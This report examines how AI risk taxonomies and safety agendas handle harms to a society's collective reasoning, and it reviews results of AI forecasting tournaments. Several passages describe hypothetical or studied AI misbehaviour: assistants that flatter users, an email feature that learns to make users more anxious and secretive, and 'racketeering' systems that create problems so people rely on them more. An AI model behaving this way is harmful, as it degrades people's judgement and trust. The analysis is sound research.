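# Collective Epistemics and Society-Wide Harm in Taxonomies of AI Risk

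## What collective epistemics means and how AI safety research is divided

Collective epistemics is how well a society gathers evidence, forms beliefs, corrects errors and decides whom to trust. Philosophers study it as social epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge. For most of its history, that theory concerned one person thinking alone. Descartes looked for truth in his own clear and distinct ideas, and the Royal Society's motto means roughly "take no one's word for it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes a newer approach, which starts from the fact that people constantly rely on one another and examines which practices and institutions make that reliance go well. Few people have tested a vaccine or dated a fossil. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that individuals have to leave much of the work of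 forming beliefs to whatever processes reliably produce and pass them on.

AI systems are now among those processes. At least 700 million people were using the leading ones every week by early 2026, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). These systems could improve a society's reasoning. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), for example, describes systems that support a team's collective memory or bring neglected sources of knowledge into archives. But AI could also make a society's reasoning worse, which is a matter for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from causing harm. Some of these bad effects can occur without anyone lying or anything malfunctioning, which makes them awkward to classify. An example that doesn't involve AI shows why.

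### A town and its water

Suppose a town hears a rumour of lead in its tap water. At first, the water is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each resident has one private clue (an odd taste, an old plumbing bill, a chat with a plumber), which points to the right answer two times in three. Residents decide one after another whether to drink from the tap or buy bottled water. Each can see what earlier residents chose, but not why. The water is in fact unsafe.

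The first resident follows her clue. The second follows his own, since even if it conflicts with her choice, the evidence is only balanced. Suppose both clues wrongly suggest that the water is safe, so both residents drink from the tap. The third resident then has two signs that the water is safe and at most one, her own clue, that it is not, so it is sensible for her to ignore her clue and drink. The fourth knows that she would have drunk whatever her clue was, so he learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to a 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues.

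With these numbers, one such town in five ends up drinking the bad water. Two clues in a row are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both correct with probability 4/9. If they split, they cancel out and the next two residents start afresh, so the odds of a good outcome are four to one, and a larger town does no better. If just 101 residents had instead written their clues on ballots and counted them, the majority would have been wrong in fewer than one town in a thousand. This is an instance of the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided people judge independently and each is right more than half the time.

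The town's residents together had the evidence they needed, but it was lost because they could see one another's choices and not the clues behind them. This happened even though nobody lied or reasoned badly. Letting everyone choose again does not necessarily help. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models people who act in successive periods and observe one another's actions. In a large group, these actions reveal almost none of the members' private information from the second period on.

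The town might leave the matter to a council of three instead, with a rule that the water is unsafe if there is lead in the mains and lead in the mains would reach the taps. Suppose they vote like this:

| | Lead in the mains? | Would it reach the taps? | Water unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

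Each councillor's views are consistent, but the council as a whole has found that the lead is there, that it reaches the taps, and that the water is safe. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

More discussion would sometimes prevent such problems. If residents had told each other their clues, the cascade could not have started in the way described. But in models of researchers who share results across a network, the philosopher Kevin Zollman found that tightly connected groups can do worse than loosely connected ones, because a misleading result reaches everybody early and the group gives up on the better option too soon. Wanting to conform also does harm, because it tends to stop people from passing on good evidence that goes against their neighbours.

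Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, named the general point. The thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group and that irrational individuals can form a rational one. A scientist who clings to a theory against strong evidence may be a poor reasoner and still help science by keeping alive an idea that others would have dropped too early. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues add that the thesis has many versions, some true and some false, depending on the standards set for individuals and groups. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, doubt that real cases support the claim that irrational individuals can form a rational group. They propose treating information cascades as a problem of cooperation. On that view, a resident who acted on her own clue when earlier choices pointed the other way might be helping her neighbours, much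 like someone who contributes to a common fund, and it would be a mistake to call her irrational.

These models are all simplified, and a real town has a laboratory, a newspaper and perhaps a lawsuit. But they do show that having honest and sensible members doesn't guarantee that a group will get things right. The same caution applies if some of the members' beliefs come from an AI system that is accurate most of the time.

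Plenty of bad public reasoning involves dishonesty or pressure. Misinformation is false or inaccurate content shared without any intent to mislead, such as a neighbour's sincere advice that boiling water removes lead. Disinformation is content made to mislead, such as a forged test result. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, whether by fair means, such as a doctor's leaflet, or unfair ones, such as a scare campaign. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, as when a water filter salesman plays on the fears of new parents. A check for false statements would not catch the salesman if everything he said was true.

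### Lists of harms and lists of problems

A risk taxonomy classifies the ways AI could cause harm. Companies, regulators and auditors use taxonomies to find risks they may have overlooked and to decide where to put safeguards. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) have gathered 1,725 entries from 74 documents into *The AI Risk Repository*, a database they continue to update. They found that people often use one word for different risks, or different words for the same risk. "Privacy", for instance, may refer to a model leaking personal data from its training material or to government surveillance of citizens.

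Slattery and colleagues sort the entries by cause and by the area in which the harm falls. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after the system goes into use. In the sorting by area, harms to collective epistemics fall under several categories. Two of these are false or misleading information and "pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality". Disinformation and influence at scale come under malicious use. Overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency, which includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled", come under human-computer interaction.

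Other lists also scatter them. Bengio and colleagues divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They put influence and manipulation under malicious use, but risks to human autonomy under systemic risks. To find everything such a list contains about public reasoning, a reader has to look in several places, and it is not always obvious what to count.

A societal-scale harm affects a whole society or its institutions, or is very widespread among individuals. A diffuse harm consists of many small effects, often from many systems, with no single event or culprit. A harm is often both, but not always. If one forged video swung an election, the harm would be societal-scale but not diffuse, because it would have an obvious culprit. The cascade in the water example is diffuse, though it harms only one town.

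A research agenda, by contrast, classifies the problems that safety researchers propose to work on. A harm only has to be serious to be included in a risk taxonomy, but to be included in an agenda it must also be something that the relevant researchers could do something about, preferably with some way to tell whether they had succeeded. A harm can therefore appear in a taxonomy but not in an agenda, even within a single document.

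It does happen in Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the approach of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. The paper names four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user gets the system to cause harm against the developer's intent.
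- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- Mistakes: the system causes harm without knowing that it will.
- Structural risks: harms that arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, which no change to one person's behaviour or one system's design would have prevented.

The rest of the paper concerns misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because they think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, makes severe harm from them much less likely. They leave out structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, the remedy often involves new norms or institutions that an AI developer is badly placed to create, and what counts as a solution may be a political question. They also restrict the paper to harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, and take no position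 on whether their examples of structural risk meet that standard. They expect better alignment techniques to make it easier to carry out whatever solutions to structural risks society chooses.

The paper's risk areas separate problems that would all leave the town's residents drinking the same water. If someone uses a highly persuasive AI system to convince residents that the water is fine, that is misuse, which the paper covers. If a chatbot agrees with whatever a worried resident already thinks, that is sycophancy, which the paper also covers, as a form of misalignment. But if residents ask several chatbots that have all picked up the same honest error about lead from similar training data, each wrong answer is a mistake, and the town's loss of independent clues is presumably a structural problem. Both are outside the paper's scope.

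### Four research areas and an equation

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) provides the division of safety research most relevant to this report, with four areas of work in machine learning (ML), the technique behind modern AI. Robustness research aims to build systems that withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring research aims to detect malicious use, tell operators when they can trust a system's predictions, and discover abilities nobody knew a model had. Alignment research tries to build systems that pursue what people value, which is hard to specify, rather than a convenient substitute such as clicks. Systemic safety research covers the setting in which people use AI, on the reasoning that even a sound system is dangerous in an insecure or badly run environment. The paper gives two examples of systemic safety work, defence against cyberattacks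 and tools to help leaders make better-informed decisions.

"Systemic safety" is easily confused with "systemic risk", which refers to harms. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), for example, sorts these harms into 13 categories and lists 50 sources that contribute to them. A harm can have a category in this taxonomy even if nobody has a research programme on it.

A year after the four-part agenda, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, connected the areas to a formula from general risk analysis:

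Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, and the hazard term in the formula represents how severe and how common it is. Exposure is the extent to which people or things come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how susceptible they are to damage from it. The equation is not meant for numerical calculation, and the multiplication signs indicate only that the factors interact. For example, the owners of a chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, reduce exposure by building far from where people live, or reduce vulnerability by giving workers protective clothing.

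Robustness reduces vulnerability, monitoring reduces exposure, and alignment reduces the hazard that the AI system itself presents. Systemic safety can act on all three factors when the danger comes from the system's surroundings. Hendrycks and colleagues had made a similar point in 2021 with the example of a wet floor. A warning sign corresponds to monitoring because it keeps people off the floor. Young adults suffer less from a fall than the elderly, which corresponds to robustness. A fan that dries the floor corresponds to systemic safety because it changes the surroundings.

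The equation works well enough for a false claim about the town's water. The hazard is the number of such claims and the harm they could do, exposure is how many residents come across them, and vulnerability is how readily residents believe them. The cascade is harder to fit in, because no false claim is circulating and no resident is especially gullible. One could call the arrangement, in which people see choices but not reasons, a systemic hazard, since Hendrycks and Mazeika define that term as a hazard from the broader social and technical system. But a researcher could not tell from that label what to measure or which of the three factors to reduce.

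Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring every safety project to trace its work directly to a particular failure, because doing so would miss the feedback loops and multiple causes in large systems. Their scheme also includes harms to public reasoning. It lists "poor epistemics" among the problems that systemic safety should reduce, and its speculative hazards include "eroded epistemics", a decline in humanity's rationality caused by widespread misinformation or highly persuasive AI, and "enfeeblement", the loss of know-how as people delegate more to machines. An extended version of the equation divides the risk by society's ability to cope with accidents. Collective epistemics seems to matter there too, since a society that is slow to notice its errors will take longer to recover from other harms.

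These harms have names, and at least one well-known scheme gives them a research area. However, in *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classified societal-scale risks by who is accountable for them and observed that most research papers on such risks had concentrated on the misalignment of a single advanced system. Researchers often name harms to public reasoning as risks but seldom adopt them as technical problems. This may be an oversight, or a consequence of testing models one at a time. It may also be a reasonable division of labour, if the work belongs to political scientists, regulators and the press.

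## Classifying harm by who is accountable

Critch and Russell classify any societal-scale harm by asking up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the AI technology behind it. A "no" settles the type of harm, and a "yes" leads to the next question.

| Question | Type of harm if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company, a military or a social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
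| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

A yes to all five questions means the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation. The "flash crash" of 2010 is an example of Type 1: share-trading algorithms from many companies interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Type 4 would include a company that knowingly lets its product spread misinformation because the product makes money.

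### A place for every harm

The method comes from fault tree analysis, which safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system could fail. An engineer studying boiler explosions might first ask whether the relief valve was working. Every possible explosion falls under either yes or no, and each later question divides its cases in the same way. Since no split leaves out a case, the end points cover every possible explosion. Critch and Russell's questions also leave out no cases, so every societal-scale harm from AI falls under one of their types.

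An exhaustive taxonomy isn't necessarily useful, as TASRA acknowledges. Dividing all harms into those that happen on prime-numbered days of the month and those that don't would be exhaustive but uninformative. TASRA considers a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests interventions that help. It classifies harms by accountability because accountability bears on where new risks may come from and which policies might reduce them.

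The question about a unified group has to come first because the later questions, about what the creators expected or wanted, make little sense if there are many creators with different aims. Critch and Russell fault a 2015 taxonomy by Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that an AI system's creators share one intention. Type 1 covers the cases where they do not, and Critch and Russell call it a hedge against gaps in the other types. It is therefore a catch-all, and knowing that a harm is Type 1 reveals little except that the harm has no single accountable creator.

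The questions can also be hard to answer. Under criminal weaponisation, Critch and Russell discuss delivery-drone software that somebody adapts so that the drones carry explosives. The software's original creators intended no harm, so the example fits the category only if whoever adapts the software also counts as a creator. Harm caused by a propagandist who uses an ordinary chatbot without adapting it is even harder to classify. It is "criminal weaponisation" if the category depends on the propagandist's aims, but if it depends on the chatbot company's, the harm is "worse than expected", or "wilful indifference" if the company foresaw it.

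### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea behind Type 1 is older than the tree. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected to the then usual division of AI risks into misuse, where people use AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, which is either a person misusing the technology or a system failing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to also consider how a technology changes the incentives people face earlier on. They give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War, which worked as intended and did harm without anyone having to misuse them. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which on one much-debated account helped to bring about a war that few had wanted.

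A less malicious user or a more careful engineer could greatly reduce the risk of misuse or an accident. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, changing one person's behaviour would make little difference to a structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

They did not mean structure to be a third category alongside the other two. For example, a fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018 was an accident with structural causes. The car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an overly sensitive car would look bad next to competitors' cars, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. *Clarifications about structural risk from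 AI*, a forum post that builds on the 2019 article, warns that a separate category for risks with important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

Critch and Russell's first question defines the category more clearly, but also more narrowly. A company under heavy competitive pressure is still a unified group, so any harm it causes belongs under one of the other types, even if its rivals would have done the same.

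### Three stories about trust and judgement

Critch and Russell illustrate their types with invented stories, several of which concern collective epistemics. In one, a team builds a chatbot that gives advice about stress. Users in a six-month trial say it helps them a lot, so the team releases a free version that anyone can download and run offline. More than half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from the source of their stress, and many start to think about leaving a job or a course. The thought would ordinarily pass, but their friends have had the same advice and are considering the same thing, so whole groups of friends leave together. Public education suffers and unemployment rises. The trial did not reveal this effect because the team had not recruited groups of friends.

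This resembles the town with the suspect water. Each person takes their friends' plans as a sign that leaving is reasonable, although all the plans trace back to one bot. The story is Type 2 in the tree, however, because a single team made the bot and did not expect it to have a major impact.

In another story, a technology company with over a billion users adds a feature that drafts their emails. When Julia invites a user to a party at eight, the feature drafts a reply asking to come at nine. It privately advises the user not to mention an earlier engagement with Kevin, because Julia might be jealous or offended. The feature learns from how often people send its drafts, and they send more of them when its explanations make them nervous, so it gradually recommends more secrecy and caution. Over some years, a large part of the population becomes anxious about writing to others, easily offended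 and distrustful. This harm is Type 3 because the company expected a major impact but no substantial risk.

The corrupt mediator scenario is also Type 3. Governments use a company's software to negotiate laws and treaties. The software learns to increase its own use, which the company had taken as a sign that it was working well. It settles the small disputes that trouble individual officials but makes the agreements between their governments more and more complicated. Eventually the governments cannot manage their foreign affairs without it. Trade declines and wars become more frequent.

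The stories describe damage to independent judgement, to trust between people and to governments' ability to deal with one another, but none of this damage affects the classification. If the advice bot's makers had foreseen its popularity but not its effects, the story would move to Type 3, even though the same jobs would be lost. Critch and Russell's example of Type 4 comes close to illustrating the same point. A firm called X-corp has an automated testing system that, much like the mediator, learns to attract users by getting them to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. The main difference is that some employees complain and the company carries on because its strategy is profitable. An outside audit finds no fault because nobody can understand the testing system.

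Classifying harms by who is accountable makes sense if the aim is to decide who should do what. The advice bot's makers needed a better forecast of its reach. The email company needed to ask users how they felt about their email, as well as count the drafts they sent. X-corp needed outside pressure and systems that an auditor could understand. But a researcher studying how AI affects trust would have to collect cases from several types. The types also obscure that the mediator and X-corp's system have much the same fault. Critch and Russell call it racketeering, in which a system that gains from engagement creates new problems for its users so that they rely on it more.

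### Scope sensitivity and other proposed remedies

One of Critch and Russell's remedies for harms like the advice bot's is scope sensitivity, making an AI system's behaviour depend on how many copies of it are running, and where. A bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park gives them a relaxing walk, but a million copies that each persuade someone to go at the same time overcrowd the park. The advice is the same in each conversation, and no copy could detect the problem from its own. A scope-sensitive bot would usually become more cautious as its use grew. Each copy would need a rough count of the others, perhaps through human overseers who limited the size of a trial.

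The advice bot would be a difficult place to start, since people can run it offline. Counting copies would not be enough either, because the advice did most of its damage among friends, whereas the park fills up whether or not the visitors know each other. The bot would therefore also need information about who its users' friends were, which is a lot of private information to give a chatbot for the sake of safety.

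Critch and Russell also suggest limiting a system's influence to the matters its makers intended, so that an advice bot would avoid actions likely to change the unemployment rate. They wrote in 2023 that methods for this were preliminary and that nobody had applied them to language systems. The limit is particularly hard to apply to beliefs, because people use these systems largely to get information, and an assistant that never changed what anyone thought would be of little use.

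For harms with no accountable creator, they call for new rules, new institutions and a new technical discipline:

- **Regulation:** Governments would regulate algorithms and their interaction with people much as they regulate food and drugs. Critch and Russell make a comparison with lead in food. The amount in any one meal can be too small to notice, but it accumulates and slowly damages mental health, so the public depends on a regulator to test for it.
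- **Oversight:** One or more institutions would watch the combined behaviour of algorithms worldwide and assess whether humanity could still redirect them or shut them down.
- **Technical work:** Researchers would learn to describe and analyse the social settings in which algorithms operate, drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. They might begin with simplified diagrams like those that software engineers use for IT systems.

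The comparison with lead suits collective epistemics well, except that regulators have no agreed way to measure how much an assistant's answers weaken a society's judgement, whereas a laboratory can measure the lead in food. The technical work would have to produce such a measure before anybody could set a limit.

### Ten flattering assistants

A harm to which many companies each contribute a little is harder to classify with the tree. Suppose ten companies each run an assistant with 10 million users, and all ten assistants agree with people slightly more than the evidence warrants, because people like it. Over a year, the flattery leads 2% of users, or 2 million people, to keep a mistaken belief that they would otherwise have dropped. If one company removes the flattery, the number falls to 1.8 million if the company keeps all its users, but stays at 2 million if they all move to the other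 nine.

Since a change by one company makes so little difference, the risk looks structural, which suggests Type 1. Critch and Russell liken that type to a tragedy of the commons, where each party gains by overusing something they all share. But their first question is about who created "the AI technology", and the answer depends on whether that phrase means AI assistants in general, which have no single accountable creator, or one company's assistant, which does.

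If the technology is a single assistant, its makers presumably expected a major impact, so the type depends on whether they expected a substantial risk. A company that has not noticed the flattery falls under Type 3. A company whose staff have measured it, and whose managers keep it for the revenue, seems to fall under Type 4. The ten companies might be split between the two types, and the same harm would then have both. A company could also admit to the flattery but argue that its own 200,000 cases are not a substantial risk to society. Each of the ten might be right about that, even if the 2 million cases together are a substantial risk.

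Type 1 seems the best answer for the harm as a whole. It leads to the remedy that Critch and Russell propose for harm that many parties cause together, which is new norms for all of them. Competition would not undo a norm that all ten companies had to follow. But Type 1 may seem to excuse the companies. Rohin Shah, commenting on a forum post called *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. That would be too generous here. Each company could measure its own assistant's flattery, and one that found it and did nothing would deserve some blame, however little it could have achieved alone. Using Type 1 for the total harm and Type 3 or 4 for each company's share would be more accurate, but a decision tree gives only one answer at a time.

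### Two other schemes from 2023

Two other schemes from the same year do not depend on what an AI system's makers expected. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides safety tests into three layers according to what the tester examines. The capability layer covers the AI system by itself, the human interaction layer covers people using it, and the systemic impact layer covers the society, economy or natural environment around it.

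The same harm can appear at every layer. For misinformation, a researcher could test how often a system produces false statements, whether those statements deceive the people who see them, and whether public trust in the media shifts once the system is widely used. A bad result at one layer does not guarantee a bad result at the next. A fake video of a cat scuba diving, for instance, is unlikely to fool anyone.

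The ten assistants are easier to handle in this scheme. Developers would measure how much each model flatters, companies building products on the models would test whether users become overconfident, and governments or other outsiders would look for changes across the population. Weidinger and colleagues assign the main responsibilities in roughly this way, though they think everyone involved bears some responsibility at each layer. They also note that some harms are hard to detect in individual interactions and become clear only across a whole system.

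Google DeepMind (2023), where Weidinger and colleagues worked, reported that 85.6% of the safety evaluations they had found concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and only 5.3% systemic impact. Sorting evaluations into these three layers therefore shows where evidence is missing, but not who should be held accountable for a harm once it is found.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts catastrophic risks by four causes: malicious use, an AI race in which competition pushes companies or countries into unsafe choices, organisational risks such as accidents at AI companies, and rogue AIs that escape human control. The flattering assistants would belong under the AI race. The paper describes a "survival of the most addictive" among social media and streaming platforms, in which platforms that refuse to hook their users lose out to platforms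 that hook them. Flattery could spread among assistants in the same way. This classification is neater than the tree's because competition is the cause regardless of what each company knew.

Other cases fit less well. The email helper is an example of what Hendrycks and colleagues call proxy gaming, the extreme pursuit of a flawed objective. They discuss proxy gaming under rogue AIs, a heading that poorly describes a feature that answers party invitations. They put persuasive AI under malicious use, but part of that discussion is about the public coming to depend entirely on fact-checking systems that work as intended, which involves no malice. They put enfeeblement under the AI race, although they think people may hand over tasks to AI simply because it is convenient.

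Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their four sources of risk interact. They also argue that work to prevent catastrophe should account for the diffuse, indirect effects of lesser harms. One of these is disinformation, which they fear could grow until a society loses any consensus on reality.

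## Better reasoning as a safety research area in the 2021 agenda

In their 2021 agenda, Hendrycks and colleagues not only named harms but also proposed projects, under the heading "Improved Epistemics and Decision Making". They gave the example of nuclear weapons, a dependable technology that became especially dangerous during the Cold War, when misunderstanding and political turbulence led to several close calls. They argued that reliable AI systems would not keep anyone safe either if the institutions in charge of them made poor decisions.

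They suggested two kinds of tool for political leaders and military command centres. One was a forecasting system that would estimate the probability of events in the coming months or years, such as an epidemic or a border conflict. Good forecasters have to combine information from many sources, and a machine might take in more of it and work faster, without partisan bias. Researchers could test the system on pivotal historical events, giving it only data from before each event.

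The other tool was an adviser that would raise questions leaders had not thought to ask. It might find similar past situations, report how they usually turned out, and suggest options and trade-offs. Unlike a forecast, which refines the estimate of a risk already identified, the adviser might reveal a risk that everybody had missed.

Hendrycks and colleagues called the approach speculative and rated its importance two out of three. They also warned that leaders might rely on forecasts too much, or take more risks because of them. The Cold War shows that a reliable technology can be dangerous in the hands of badly informed people. It is weaker evidence that these tools would help, because the agenda doesn't explain what a forecast would have changed in any specific close call.

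### Advice for leaders and protection for the public

A year later, Hendrycks and Mazeika described the harms more fully. Under "eroded epistemics", they describe states and parties running personalised disinformation campaigns, which could radicalise individuals and worsen collective decisions. Under "enfeeblement", they add that people whose work no longer has economic value would have little reason to acquire knowledge or skills.

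Both are harms to the public, but the research area that Hendrycks and Mazeika call "ML for Improving Epistemics" focuses on political leaders. They hope for systems that forecast geopolitical events better than humans can, help find crucial considerations, and point out inconsistencies in a leader's thinking. Their main example, the Cuban Missile Crisis, again comes from the Cold War. The projects do not include tools that help ordinary people check claims.

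The name therefore covers both giving leaders better advice and protecting the public's reasoning from AI. In the town with the suspect water, a mayor with an excellent forecasting system might learn early that the pipes were likely to leach lead. But a persuasive chatbot could still convince residents that the water was fine, and they might not believe the mayor.

For the second aim, Hendrycks and Mazeika do claim that the area could reduce the risks from highly persuasive AI and "directly counteract" eroded epistemics, but they do not explain how. One possibility is that a system that finds flaws in leaders' thinking might make them harder to fool when they are targets of persuasion, though that would protect only a few people. Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest detecting dishonest AI, since many, though not all, forms of persuasion are dishonest.

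To counter enfeeblement, they recommend AI that promotes human values and avoids taking power, and they do not mention the epistemics area as a remedy. Forecasting tools could make enfeeblement worse if officials stopped practising their own judgement.

### How to score a forecast

Forecasting attracted a lot of work after 2021, partly because it is easy to score. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the method used on Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting tournaments. The basic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

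Log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A forecaster who gave 100% to the outcome that occurred scores 0, and any lower probability gives a negative score. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong score very low. A forecaster who said 99% and was wrong scores −4.6, and one who said 99.9% scores −6.9.

Under the log score, forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose the question is whether a fair die will show a six, which has a probability of about 17%. Saying 17% scores −0.45 on average, compared with −0.54 for saying 5% and −0.50 for saying 30%. A simpler rule, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to the actual outcome, would encourage them to exaggerate, because saying 5% would score 0.80 on average and saying 17% would score 0.72.

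Metaculus then compares forecasters with one another using a peer score, which is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. Suppose two people forecast whether a town's water will fail a lead test, and one says 80% while the other says 60%. The forecaster who said 80% gets a peer score of about 29 if the water fails and about -69 if it passes.

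Metaculus's scores for one team against another appear to work the same way. If so, a 20-point lead on a yes-or-no question is like giving the actual outcome 61% when the opponent gave it 50%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 50.1%.

### From Autocast to the Metaculus Cup

Autocast, an early benchmark from 2022, closely followed the test the agenda had proposed. Its makers, who included Hendrycks and Mazeika, took questions from forecasting tournaments and sorted news articles by date, so that a model would see only articles published before the forecast. The models did far worse than human forecasters.

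Metaculus has since compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots, in six seasons. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for all six:

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
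|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots showed no clear improvement through the first four seasons. By spring 2026 they had nearly closed a gap that had been about 20 points a year earlier. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one in summer 2026 would occur by chance more than 90% of the time.

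This doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring result, from 99 questions, is compatible with anything from a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals to a lead of more than 2 for the bots. Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The best individual humans also remain ahead. Four professionals beat every bot in the summer season, although professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

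Larger teams of bots did worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 bots in the summer season scored −12.08. This is consistent with the jury theorem, because the extra bots were weaker forecasters and many probably ran on the same few models. The maker of one open-source bot included xAI's Grok in a group of models because Grok's forecasts were less correlated with the others'.

The Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and machines, has about fifty questions a season. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) reported that humans took the first two places in the spring of 2026 and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) noted that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup, with two humans behind it. AI systems took the top two places in September, and *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported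 that no AI had won before. Luck plays a large part in any single contest of this size, so the comparison between teams is better evidence of how well AI systems forecast relative to humans.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different benchmark, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the human forecasts used for comparison date from 2024. The objection is reasonable, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. Good Judgment also reports that AI has not equalled its forecasters in a small sample of client work. Its claim that Metaculus's professionals win by a large margin no longer holds after the two 2026 seasons.

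### Whether better forecasts change decisions

In the agenda, the purpose of better forecasts was to improve decisions, but a more accurate forecast does not always change a decision. Suppose the town's mayor will hand out bottled water if the chance of lead in the tap water is above 10%. She will act differently if a forecast is corrected from 5% to 15%, but not if it is corrected from 40% to 60%.

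There is some evidence that people use AI forecasts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) presents forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, alongside those of political experts. Founders of forecasting start-ups have told Astral Codex Ten that they make money by trading on AI forecasts. If so, the forecasts at least affect investments. Neither case involves a leader who changed course in a crisis, which is what the Cold War argument is about.

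Tournament scores are weak evidence of how useful the bots would be in such a crisis. Typical questions in the spring season were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A president deciding between a blockade and an air strike needs to know what would follow from each, but only the forecast for the chosen option can be scored. The bots also depend heavily on news searches, and in October 1962 much of the crucial information was secret.

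The adviser that raises neglected questions is even harder to evaluate. Evaluators can check a forecast about Tesla by the end of the quarter, but no later event settles whether a consideration was crucial or whether the leader would have thought of it anyway. This may be partly why forecasting has tournaments but there is no equally well-developed test for raising neglected questions.

### The capability-externality objection

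Hendrycks and Mazeika called the epistemics area "tentative" because of capabilities externalities, their term for gains in general AI ability that come as a side effect of safety research. A more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. They therefore ask researchers to measure both the safety improvement and any change in general ability, and to prefer methods that improve safety without making the model more capable.

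Forecasting looks like a clear case for concern because work on it could also advance general capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire for judging whether a project mainly improves safety lists "general prediction" as a general capability, along with reasoning and planning. It is difficult to see how a system could become a superhuman forecaster of world events without being very good at prediction in general. A project that matches an item on the list does not automatically fail, but Hendrycks and Mazeika say the area would be less fruitful if such gains in general capabilities proved hard to avoid.

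So far, most of the benefit seems to have gone from general AI to forecasting. The bots run on models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic built for general use. Metaculus has its own set of bots, which differ mainly in the model they use. Their instructions, which have changed little since 2024, are to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome might come about. The winner of the spring season, GreeneiBot2, runs several news and web searches, has general models make forecasts, and combines the results. Little of this would help a company build a more capable model.

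Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended roughly this division of labour, arguing that safety researchers could leave general abilities to the rest of the field and use the results afterwards. However, the tournaments do not rule out an externality. Forecasting questions are convenient for training because they have clear answers, and a company that trained a general model on them might also improve the model's reasoning on other subjects.

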